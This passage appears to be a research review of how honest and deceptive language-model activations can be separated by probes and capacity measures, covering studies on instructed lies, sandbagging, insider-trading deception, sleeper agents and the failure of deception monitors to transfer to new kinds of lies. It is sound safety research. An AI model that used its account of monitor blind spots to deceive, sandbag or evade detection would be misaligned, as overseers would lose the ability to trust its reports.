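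Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders rather than calculating capacity. These networks describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They averaged the features under each instruction and compared the averages by distance, angle and which features were active. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16. Where they diverged most in Gemma is less clear, because the main text puts the peak at layer 21 while the appendix describes strong shifts from layer 16 to layer 32.

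In Llama, the truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer (1 means the same direction). This suggests that a change of wording alone does not produce the large shift seen under the deceptive instruction. But unlike the neutral instruction, the deceptive one also changed the task by asking for wrong answers, so the shift could reflect dishonesty, the reversal of the answer, or both.

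Two classes can have distant averages and still be hard to separate if their activations spread widely around those averages. Long and colleagues partly address this by plotting individual features. At layers 16 and 32, the two features that differed most between the two instructions formed distinct clusters for each instruction on CommonClaim, with little overlap. Some separation was to be expected, because they chose the features for that difference.

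In a separate analysis, probes were trained to predict "True" or "False" under each instruction. The table gives the accuracy of a probe designed to work for both affirmative and negated statements.

| Model | Layer | Truthful instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 53% | 52% |
| Llama | 12 | 70% | 69% |
| Llama | 16 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama | 32 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma | 14 | 54% | 53% |
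| Gemma | 21 | 83% | 84% |
| Gemma | 32 | 86% | 75% |

The probes were close to chance in the first quarter of Llama's layers and the first third of Gemma's, then improved quickly. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts and that later layers reverse the answer. The probes cannot establish this, because the researchers trained a separate one for each instruction. If the model always obeys, the fact determines the reply under each instruction, so a probe could be detecting either, as with Jayabahu's first probe for the secret bit. It would help to apply a probe trained under the truthful instruction to the deceptive cases. Its classification of each statement would stay the same if it detects the fact and reverse if it detects the reply.

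They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In Llama, true and false statements about cities formed separate clusters from about layer 8. For CommonClaim and another varied dataset, CounterFact, the clusters overlapped at every layer shown. These plots compare true with false statements under a single instruction, so they do not show that honest and deceptive activations overlap. A flat boundary might also still separate the true and false statements in these two datasets. In varied text, the directions with the most variance may reflect topic or sentence length, and the truth of a statement may lie along a direction that the plot leaves out.

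### What early and late layers would show

If honest and deceptive activations separate in the early layers, the most likely reason is the wording of the instruction. Attention can carry the word "dishonest" to the last token before the model has computed whether the statement is true. After fine-tuning, near-perfect separation can appear within three layers, which is also very early for a decision based on the facts. The model may instead be detecting the kind of prompt it was trained to answer with a lie.

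In the late layers, the activations have to determine the next token, so separability may reflect the chosen answer. Whether this affects a comparison of honesty and deception depends on the dataset. If a model always follows its instruction, a study like that of Long and colleagues has four kinds of case:

| Instruction | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | True | "True" |
| Truthful | False | "False" |
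| Deceptive | True | "False" |
| Deceptive | False | "True" |

If the dataset contained only true statements, every honest answer would be "True" and every deceptive answer "False". A late layer could then separate the classes perfectly by encoding only the next word. With equal numbers of true and false statements, each answer is equally common in both classes, so the next word alone cannot distinguish them.

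A layer can encode both the truth of a statement and the model's answer without making honest and deceptive cases linearly separable. Suppose it encodes truth on a horizontal axis and the answer on a vertical one. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the honest cases at two opposite corners and the deceptive cases at the other two, so no straight line can separate them. If a flat boundary does separate the classes in a balanced dataset, the layer must also encode something else, such as the instruction or the mismatch between fact and answer.

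A researcher could pool all four kinds of case and measure separability at each layer three times, labelling the same activations by instruction, by fact and by answer. If separability by instruction and by fact rises at earlier layers than separability by answer, this would suggest that the model combines the instruction and the fact to choose its answer. The order would not prove this, since separability can rise at a layer that the model does not use for the decision.

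Two further prompts would help to isolate deception. The first could set up an openly agreed code in which the model replies "True" to false statements and "False" to true ones, so that the answers are reversed but nobody is deceived. If the activations under this prompt resemble those under the deceptive instruction, the original shift probably reflects the reversal. The second could mention a dishonest assistant but ask for correct answers. If the activations under this prompt resemble those under the deceptive instruction, the shift probably reflects the wording.

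### Choosing the best layer

If a researcher picks the layer that scores highest on the test data, that score will tend to be too high, because the layer came first partly by chance.

Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy inflates the reported accuracy. If probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 100 answers, their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best layer would score about 79% on average, or about 73% with 1,000 answers. Searching every combination of 32 layers and 50 tokens, with 100 answers, would raise the best score to about 85%. The inflation is smaller in practice because probes at neighbouring layers and tokens use similar activations and tend to make the same errors.

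The data may favour one layer only weakly, as Long and colleagues' results show. For Llama under the deceptive instruction, ordinary logistic probes had average accuracies between 66% and 71% at every layer from 14 to 30, with reported spreads of about 4 to 8 points. The best layer, 16, was less than one point ahead of layer 26. The best layer also varied with the type of statement and the instruction. Accuracy for Llama's probes peaked near layer 14 on simple statements and layer 16 on more varied ones, while accuracy for Gemma's logistic probes peaked at layer 29 under the truthful instruction and layer 21 under the deceptive one.

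To avoid the bias from picking the best-scoring layer, researchers can train probes on one set of answers, choose the layer on another and report the score on a third. To test a probe on a new kind of deception, they must also choose the layer without using labels from the new dataset. Otherwise the result depends on already having labelled examples of the deception the probe is supposed to detect. Reporting the score at every layer also helps readers judge the result. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a real difference will usually appear at several neighbouring layers, and a high score at just one is more likely to be luck.

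## What has been measured on honest and deceptive activations

Searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no study that computes manifold capacity on honest and deceptive activations. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues use manifold capacity to study grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after fitting its training data. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory from class labels to continuous quantities. The closest work on language models is still by Kirsanov and colleagues on prompts and by Chun and colleagues on written reasoning.

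The closest evidence on dishonesty comes from probes, effective rank and similarities between activations. Depending on the study, "dishonest" can mean that a model was trained on wrong answers, read a wrong answer, recommended deception or lied when instructed to.

### Models trained on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. Both versions were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" because there is no evidence that the second version still knows the right answers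 or intends to mislead anyone.

Zolfaghari averaged each text's activations over its tokens and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The table gives AUROCs, except in the last column. "Before training" refers to applying the same procedure to the original model, and "unrelated data" is a control described below.

| Model | Best layer | Before training | MMLU | Paraphrases | Unrelated data | Effective rank across layers |
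|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 (layer 1) | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 | 1.000 | 1.1–389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 (layer 2) | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.999 | 1.1–270 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 (layer 3) | 0.819 | 0.993 | 0.55 | 0.994 | 94–234 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 (layer 2) | 0.720–0.746 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.992 | 61–188 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9997 (layer 23) | 0.725 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 | 1.000 | 2.6–260 |

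In four of the five models, the probe scored perfectly within the first three layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.495 and 0.500, so overfitting does not explain this result. Answer length alone scored at most 0.522, so it does not explain the result either.

The "before training" column shows that the two classes also differed in their text. The original model has one set of weights, so identical text would have produced identical activations. Presumably one class contained the right answers and the other the wrong ones. After training, the classes therefore differed in both text and weights.

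To find out how much the weights matter, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random subsets of data, regardless of whether the answers were right or wrong. Probes told the two versions apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning itself leaves what Zolfaghari calls a fingerprint on the activations, and this fingerprint is just as separable as the supposed difference between honesty and dishonesty.

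Zolfaghari argues that the two signals are largely distinct because the direction that separates the unrelated versions is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the honest and dishonest versions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05 in every model. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If each pair of adapters has its own fingerprint, we would expect a low similarity even if the "honesty" direction were only the fingerprint of the honest and dishonest pair.

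A better test would be to train several pairs of honest and dishonest models, fit the probe on some pairs and apply it to the others. Zolfaghari trained three such pairs of Gemma-2-2B models with different random seeds, but reports the probe results for each pair separately.

The same problem affects the transfer to MMLU, a collection of exam questions from which Zolfaghari used seven subjects, ranging from biology to philosophy. Probes trained on TruthfulQA worked almost perfectly on MMLU in four models. The activations for both datasets came from the same two versions of each model. The probes may have detected a general representation of dishonesty, but probes that only distinguished the two versions would transfer just as well.

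Zolfaghari reworded TruthfulQA questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the questions into another language and back. Each test used 106 questions, and the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording of the training questions. This is hard to reconcile with the success on MMLU, whose questions resemble the training data much less than paraphrases do. Another possible explanation is that the adapters in the paraphrase test had different settings, since Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment. If the probe came from one pair of adapters and the activations from another, a probe that relied on a fingerprint would score close to chance.

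Zolfaghari also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes, by adding it to the honest version's activations during generation. In Llama, the share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 80%, but it also rose to 78% when Zolfaghari subtracted the direction. Most of the steered Llama answers that Zolfaghari inspected were meaningless repetition. The share of wrong answers did not rise steadily with the strength of the intervention in any of the models, so the experiment does not establish whether the direction has any causal role.

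The effective rank describes the activations of both classes together. In some layers of Llama and Qwen it is close to 1, so about 99% of the variance lies along a single direction. In the Gemma models it never falls below 60. Zolfaghari suggests that Llama and Qwen compress the distinction between honest and dishonest into one direction, while Gemma spreads it over many.

However, the direction with the most variance is not necessarily the one that separates the classes. Some language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at the first token. Averaging over tokens dilutes these values more in long texts than in short ones, so the activations could spread out along one direction according to length. Zolfaghari did find a layer in which 1% of the coordinates held 99.9% of the squared magnitude. Conversely, Gemma's activations could vary in 60 directions while the two classes differ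 in only one. Measuring how much of the variance lies along the line between the class centres would help settle the question.

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a similar case with three versions of a Qwen-3 model, one trained on ordinary preference data, one trained to give long answers and one trained to flatter. The training hardly changed the model's behaviour. The average flattery scores were 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and the version trained for length wrote only about 1% more than the ordinary one. Yet a probe at layer 6 identified the versions perfectly. The submission presents this as evidence of a hidden misaligned objective, but a fine-tuning fingerprint would explain it equally well.

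### The dimensions of correctness

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the fingerprint in *The Confidence Manifold* by using the same weights for both classes. They gave 11 models TruthfulQA questions with ready-made right or wrong answers and recorded the activation at the last token. The study measures correctness rather than deception, because a wrong answer that the model did not write is not a lie by the model.

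The researchers found the directions along which the activations vary most closely with the label, kept between 1 and 32 of them, and trained a probe on those alone. For every model, the probe did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. An earlier version of *The Confidence Manifold* gave 3 to 8 for nine models. GPT-2's AUROC peaked at 0.758 with 3 dimensions and fell to 0.621 with 32, whereas Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 0.951 to 0.939.

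The other dimensions may still contain information about correctness despite the decline. Each extra dimension gives a probe another way to fit chance patterns in its training data, so the best number of dimensions also depends on how many labelled answers there are. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a second test on five models, in which they swapped part of the activation between a right and a wrong answer and checked whether the predicted correctness flipped. The swap worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions.

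Within the small subspace, assigning each activation to the class with the closer average worked as well as the trained probe. More elaborate classifiers, including some with curved boundaries, came within 0.02 of the linear probe's AUROC. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two classes have much the same shape and differ mainly in position.

If lies behaved the same way, honest and deceptive activations would vary along similar axes, and capacity would depend mainly on the distance between the class centres relative to the spread the classes share. But the 2 to 8 dimensions are not an effective dimension in capacity theory's sense. Two clouds can differ along a single line while each varies in 100 other directions, and this extra variation makes it harder for a typical readout to separate them.

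*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports many more directions that encode deception, about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. The researchers studied arguments that Llama and Qwen models wrote about factual questions, some of them in favour of plausible but wrong answers. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this.

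This method can find many directions even if the classes differ along only one. Suppose each probe points 60 degrees away from the true difference between the class centres because it was trained on limited data. Removing the probe's direction then leaves 87% of the difference. After ten removals, 24% remains, and a new probe may be able to detect it. The count therefore shows how hard the signal is to remove, not how many independent features it has.

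### Whether deceptive states are less stable

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked whether deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of the activation space than honest ones. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a pay rise by correcting the mistake. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. A deceptive label therefore means that the model advised deceiving someone else, though it may have been honest with the user.

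Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, generated new answers to the same dilemma, and added random noise to the activations. In all three tests, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They infer that deception is metastable, meaning that a small disturbance is enough to end it.

For newly generated answers, this asymmetry follows from the models being honest most of the time. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest 80% of the time. Both answers come from the same process, so the model should switch from honest to deceptive as often as from deceptive to honest. If each switch happens 100 times, half of the 200 deceptive first answers change, but only an eighth of the 800 honest ones. Deceptive answers would then change at four times the rate of honest ones, whatever the shape of the regions. The same reasoning applies to the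 paraphrases if the first wording is no different in kind from the others, but not to the noise test, which compares undisturbed answers with disturbed ones.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the geometry more directly by moving in small steps between two activations that led to the same answer and checking whether that answer kept more than half of the probability along the way. In Gemma 3 12B, it did so on all 192 paths between honest activations but on only 161 of the 192 between deceptive ones. In Qwen 3 4B, every path passed. With the strongest noise, 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

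The researchers interpret the failures in Gemma as holes in the deceptive region, or gaps between separate islands. This is puzzling, because they used activations from the last layer. If the model only rescaled these and multiplied them by its output matrix, such holes could not exist, because when two activations each give an answer more than half of the probability, so does every point on the path between them. Either some paths started at activations that gave the answer less than half, or the model processed the activations further before producing its output.

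The deceptive activations in Gemma were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.94 for the honest ones. If all activations are scaled to the same length, the deceptive cloud has about 1.4 times the spread of the honest one. The deceptive region can be narrower even though its cloud is wider, because the region includes every activation that would lead to a deceptive answer, while the cloud includes only those that occurred, many of which could lie near the region's edge. Capacity and effective radius describe the cloud, so one might expect the deceptive class to have a larger radius in this model.

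### Residual rank during a lie

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measures the spread of activations within a single response. The activations of all its tokens at one layer form the rows of a matrix, and the singular values *σ*₁, *σ*₂, … of this matrix give its extent along successive directions, from largest to smallest. The residual rank is the share that lies outside the first eight:

residual rank = 1 − (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₈) / (sum of all *σ*ᵢ)

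Nyoma measures how many directions the tokens' activations extend in and averages the result over layers. Nyoma interprets a high value as a sign of conflict between what the model knows and what it says.

In the first experiment, Nyoma trained GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless the question contained a trigger word. A second model, the "naive liar", learned the same false answers but never learned the true ones. In the smaller GPT-2, the average residual rank was 0.076 for honest answers, 0.165 for triggered lies and 0.077 for the naive liar. Nyoma concludes that the measure responds to conflict rather than to error.

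But the trigger added tokens to the questions that contained it, and residual rank depends on the number of tokens. In the extreme case where a ten-token text extends equally in ten directions, its residual rank is 0.20, and two more tokens raise it to 0.33. The honest model and the naive liar, which both answered questions without a trigger, had almost the same residual rank. Adding an irrelevant word as long as the trigger to their questions would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger's length.

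Nyoma then asked ordinary instruction-following models to lie as part of a fictional game. Residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question in all 18 cases for Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 for Phi-3-mini. Because the instruction to lie made the prompts longer, Nyoma reran the test on the smallest model after padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens. The padding raised the average for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies.

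Padding equalises the number of tokens but not the variety of the text. Repeating one word adds little to the spread of the activations, while a paragraph of instructions about a fictional game can add a lot. A fairer comparison would use an instruction to answer correctly, similar in length and wording to the game instructions.

In a further experiment, a bluffing game, the models had to make the user believe something false and could choose the lie themselves. The comparison prompt was nearly the same length but asked them to help a teammate. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 24 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini. This is the best evidence in the study that the measure reflects more than length, although the two prompts also differ in wording.

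Nyoma also trained a linear probe on lies about geography, and it detected lies about science and history perfectly. But all the lies used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Whether a flat boundary is enough

Manifold capacity measures only how well flat boundaries can separate honest from deceptive activations. If separating them required a curved boundary, capacity would be low even though the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart.

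Moustafa and colleagues compared linear probes with two alternatives. The first, a quadratic probe, also uses products of coordinates, so it can draw curved boundaries. The second starts by reducing the activations to two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, to avoid confusing negation with falsehood. They trained all of the probes on the same examples of lying and tested them on the four datasets from Liars' Bench.

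In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the quadratic probe beat the linear probe on only one of the four datasets, where both scored below chance. On the Convincing Game, the quadratic probe scored 0.67 and the linear probe 0.84. The two-direction probe did slightly better than the linear probe on the Gender Secret data, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.56. In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on denials of hazardous knowledge, which is higher than the linear probe's 0.35 but still close to chance. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that more flexible probes help only in some cases.

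The main weakness of this comparison is that it tests only whether a boundary carries over to new kinds of lie. A curved boundary might separate the classes well within one dataset and still fail on another, particularly since a quadratic probe has more parameters to fit. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on each evaluation dataset, but only a linear one. In Mistral it reached at least 0.95 on three datasets, which leaves little room for improvement. In Gemma it reached 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79, and nobody has tested whether a nonlinear probe would do better there. The researchers also ran no significance tests.

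Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, argues that linear probes are likely to miss deception that arises naturally. Manson starts from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Linear probes detected the triggered state almost perfectly, but the Anthropic researchers warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger. Zolfaghari's fingerprint shows that this concern is reasonable.

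Manson proposes to measure the path that a token's activation takes through the layers instead. The measure, called semantic surface area, adds up the length *S*ᵢ of each step and the curvature *κ*ᵢ of the path at that step, with a weight *γ* on the curvature:

*A*′ = Σ (*S*ᵢ + *γκ*ᵢ)

Distances count for more in directions that affect next-token scores more strongly. The value is higher when a model's activations move further and change direction more often.

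Manson tested two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, on conversations in which the assistant had a reason to hide something about its earlier recommendation. Three other language models judged how open each reply was. Among Llama's replies to the deceptive prompts, the average surface area was 1,276 for replies unanimously rated low in openness, 2,971 for medium, and 2,396 for high. The medium group contained only five replies and the high group only two.

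The results for Gemma are weaker still. The judges gave the same labels to all 61 of its unanimously rated replies to the deceptive prompts, so there were no groups to compare. They rated 60 of the 63 replies to the honest prompts as evasive, so the significant result that Manson reports for these prompts (*p* = 0.048) compares 60 replies with 3.

A more basic problem is that Manson never trained a linear probe on these activations, so the study gives no evidence that a flat boundary would fail where surface area succeeds. In both models, replies that explained something had a higher surface area than evasive ones, and a linear probe might detect that difference too. Training a probe on the same replies and comparing both methods on held-out conversations would test whether surface area does better.

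Cho and colleagues compared linear and curved boundaries within a single dataset and found that the curved ones added almost nothing, but only for correctness, so the question remains open for deception. A capacity study could train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If only the nonlinear probe succeeded, a low capacity would mean that the information was present but not linearly separable.

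### Controls for a capacity study

Comparing separability requires the same number of answers for every model, layer and class. Zolfaghari used up to 800 answers per class for Llama and 500 for Gemma-2-2B. If the labels were meaningless, this difference alone would make Gemma's classes appear 60% easier to separate.

Shuffling the labels gives the capacity expected by chance, but it does not reveal a fingerprint. Zolfaghari's probes passed this check because their labels matched a real difference, though perhaps not a difference in honesty. A study therefore also needs a label that is unrelated to honesty and just as easy for a probe to detect. For fine-tuned models, it could compare two versions trained on different sets of correct answers. For instructed lying, it could compare a prompt for a cheerful, honest assistant with a prompt for a gloomy, honest one.

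Zolfaghari's probes scored an AUROC of about 1.0 on both the honesty label and the irrelevant one, so AUROC could not show which difference was greater. Capacity might show this, because two pairs of classes can both be perfectly separable and still have very different capacities. If the honest and deceptive classes had a clearly higher capacity than the irrelevant ones, the result would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of fine-tuning or prompting.

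Researchers should keep answers to the same question together when they split the data. In an early version of the fingerprint control, Zolfaghari found identical activations in the training and test data, probably because short or formulaic answers had produced the same averages. A probe could then score well by matching test activations to identical ones in its training data.

Duplicates also distort capacity. Shuffling the labels of individual answers makes the capacity expected by chance too low, as it does when several answers share a scenario. Removing duplicates, or shuffling the labels of whole groups of duplicates, prevents this.

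A study needs several wordings of each question and of each instruction to lie. Cho and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of every answer, and their probe achieved an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it was not trained on. Nyoma's role-play lies, by contrast, all came from one template. The models and their settings must stay the same across wordings, or a change in the adapters could be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

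As with different kinds of lie, a researcher could calculate capacity for each wording separately and then for a mixture with the same total number of answers, to see whether a typical readout could work for all the wordings.

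## What separability on a benchmark implies about new cases

Even with these controls, honest and deceptive activations could be easy to separate on a benchmark, and we might still learn little about lies that nobody has collected yet. How much we learn depends on what the researchers keep fixed when they move to new data.

Papers use "generalisation" for three different tests. A held-out test trains a probe on part of a benchmark and scores it on the rest. A transfer test freezes that probe and applies it to a different kind of deception. A retraining test trains a new probe on that second kind of deception and scores it on held-out answers of the same kind.

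Monitoring relies on transfer, because new kinds of lies will appear before anyone has labelled examples of them. If a probe retrained on a new kind of lie performs well, the activations contain the necessary information, but the probe already in use may still fail to detect those lies, as happened with Mistral's denials of hazardous knowledge.

### An easier cue that disappears

Suppose a model's activations vary along two axes. The behavioural axis responds to deception, and deceptive answers score on average 1 higher on it than honest ones. The surface axis responds to something that merely accompanies deception in the benchmark, such as the wording of the prompt, and deceptive answers score on average 3 higher on it. On both axes, the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1.

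The best linear probe weights each axis by how far apart the classes are on it, so the surface axis gets three times the weight of the other. Along the probe's direction, the classes are √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 standard deviations apart. This gives an AUROC of Φ(3.16/√2) = 0.99, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

In a new setting without the surface cue, the classes still differ by 1 on the behavioural axis, but the old probe's direction lies mostly along the surface axis. The classes are therefore only 0.32 apart along that direction, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. A probe trained in the new setting would put no weight on the surface axis and reach an AUROC of 0.76. The cue could also reverse, so that honest answers have the suspicious wording.

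| Setting | Probe | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Old | 0.99 | 80% |
| Surface cue absent | Old | 0.59 | 2% |
| Surface cue absent | New | 0.76 | 9% |
| Surface cue reversed | Old | 0.04 | 0% |
| Surface cue reversed | New | 0.99 | 80% |

One could not predict this from the benchmark AUROC or capacity, because both would be the same if the whole difference of 3.16 lay on the behavioural axis, in which case the old probe would keep working.

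The last column also assumes that someone resets the cut-off in each setting, which requires honest answers from that setting. With the benchmark's cut-off, the share of answers flagged depends on where the new answers fall on the surface axis. If they all fall where the benchmark's honest answers did, the probe has an AUROC of 0.59 and flags 1% of the honest answers and 2% of the lies. If they all fall where the benchmark's lies did, perhaps because every prompt now mentions lying, the AUROC is the same but the probe flags 70% of the honest answers and 80% of the lies.

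### From instructed lies to other kinds

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, produced the first prominent results and many of the datasets that later transfer studies use. They trained a probe with the "honest person" and "deceptive person" instructions and tested it in scenarios such as insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the model's deception in these scenarios as spontaneous. Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROC was above 0.96 on insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Later work found that such probes also flag fiction and role-play.

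Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, and it transferred much less well, with an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on the Convincing Game from Liars' Bench but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a part of MASK in which the model knows the relevant facts. The change of model may explain some of the drop on sandbagging. Missing information does not explain the poor transfer for most of the datasets, because probes trained on the datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

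They then wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The probe that did best on a validation set averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. To see how much of the gain was luck, they chose a probe on one half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so luck does not explain all of the gain.

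Anyone running a monitor has to choose a probe before seeing the lies it must detect. Natarajan and colleagues approximated this with artificial datasets, one for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the general probe for 12. Specialised probes are therefore worth having if one knows what kind of deception to expect. They do not solve the problem of detecting unexpected kinds, and even the best specialised probes, chosen after the fact, fell far short of probes trained on the target dataset.

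In one of their examples, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes partly detect obedience. If the general probe had learned to do the same, that would explain the result, since the truthful answer goes against the role.

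A probe can also transfer to new data without detecting deception if those data keep the cue it learned in training. Nyoma trained a probe only on English lies, and it detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000, even after the honest prompts were padded to the same length as the lying ones. This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on English words. But translation preserves a prompt's meaning, so a probe that detects an instruction to lie would transfer just as well as one that detects lying.

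### Which components transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of the activations that transfers to new cases. They used four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets and averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 over each response. The training data were 231 answers to role-play scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to lie. The other three datasets were Insider Trading Report, Insider Trading Confirm, and Sandbagging. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and has to say whether it did so. In Sandbagging, the prompt tells the model to underperform on some tasks.

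| Dataset | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the right-hand column used only each answer's positions along the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. So these components contain enough information to detect the new lies, but the role-play probe combines them badly.

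Yoo and Skapars searched for a better subset of components by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, stopping when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They used the new dataset's labels to choose components, but the probe's weights always came from the role-play data. The search selected an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The resulting probes reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on Insider Trading Report and 0.83 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. Probes that used the same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both.

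Yoo and Skapars could not reliably find these components by picking the ones that best separate honest from deceptive answers. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. Those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new dataset did well on Insider Trading Report but worse than chance on Sandbagging. They also overlapped little with the components that the search found, sharing 4 of 13, 1 of 7 and 4 of 14 on the three datasets.

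It makes sense that both rankings fail, because a component transfers only if it separates the classes in both datasets and in the same direction. Suppose the components vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The role-play probe then weights each component by the difference between the class means in the role-play data. The component's contribution to the separation on the new data is this weight times the difference between the class means in the new data.

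| Component | Difference in role-play | Difference in new data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ranks first on the role-play data but is useless on the new data. B ranks first on the new data, but it has the wrong sign in the role-play probe, so alone it would have an AUROC of 0.08. Only C transfers, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that combines all three has an AUROC of 0.5 because B cancels C.

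The search result does not prove that role-play and insider trading share a representation of deception. Even if the role-play weights had nothing to do with the new data, they would have the right sign for about half of the 100 components, and the search could pick from those. If those components accounted for half of the squared distance between the classes, ideal weights on them would give an AUROC of about 0.86 on Insider Trading Report and 0.79 on Sandbagging. The search did better than this, but the estimate is rough. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how high an AUROC it can reach by chance.

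A further experiment avoids this objection because it uses no labels from the new data. The language model GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component received more than 6, and 19 received a 6 in two separate runs. A probe on those 19 scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging. These scores are 78% and 25% of the way from the original probe's scores to the search's.

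Yoo and Skapars tested a single model, layer and training dataset, and did not test whether removing the chosen components changed the model's behaviour. The components may also have little to do with deception. One highly rated component distinguishes denying or deflecting from giving details, and another responds to defensive, public-relations language.

### Lies and honest answers with the same words

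A component for denial would transfer from role-play to insider trading because liars in both tend to deny things, but it would fail wherever honest answers are also denials. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Lies*, using the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous knowledge. In 125 of its 139 lies, Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing an answer it had shown it knew. Flagging every reply that denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, without reading any activations.

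Al Zami and colleagues extended an earlier method that has a model play honest and deceptive characters, then subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction. They added deceptive characters who falsely deny knowing things, and honest characters who either don't know or give the answer. The new direction ranked the benchmark's lies better, but mostly because it responded to the words of a denial. A direction built from the added characters alone flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

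To remove the effect of wording, one test kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest answer. At the model's middle layer, none of the directions from role-play scored above the range of 1,000 random directions at separating the lies from the honest answers.

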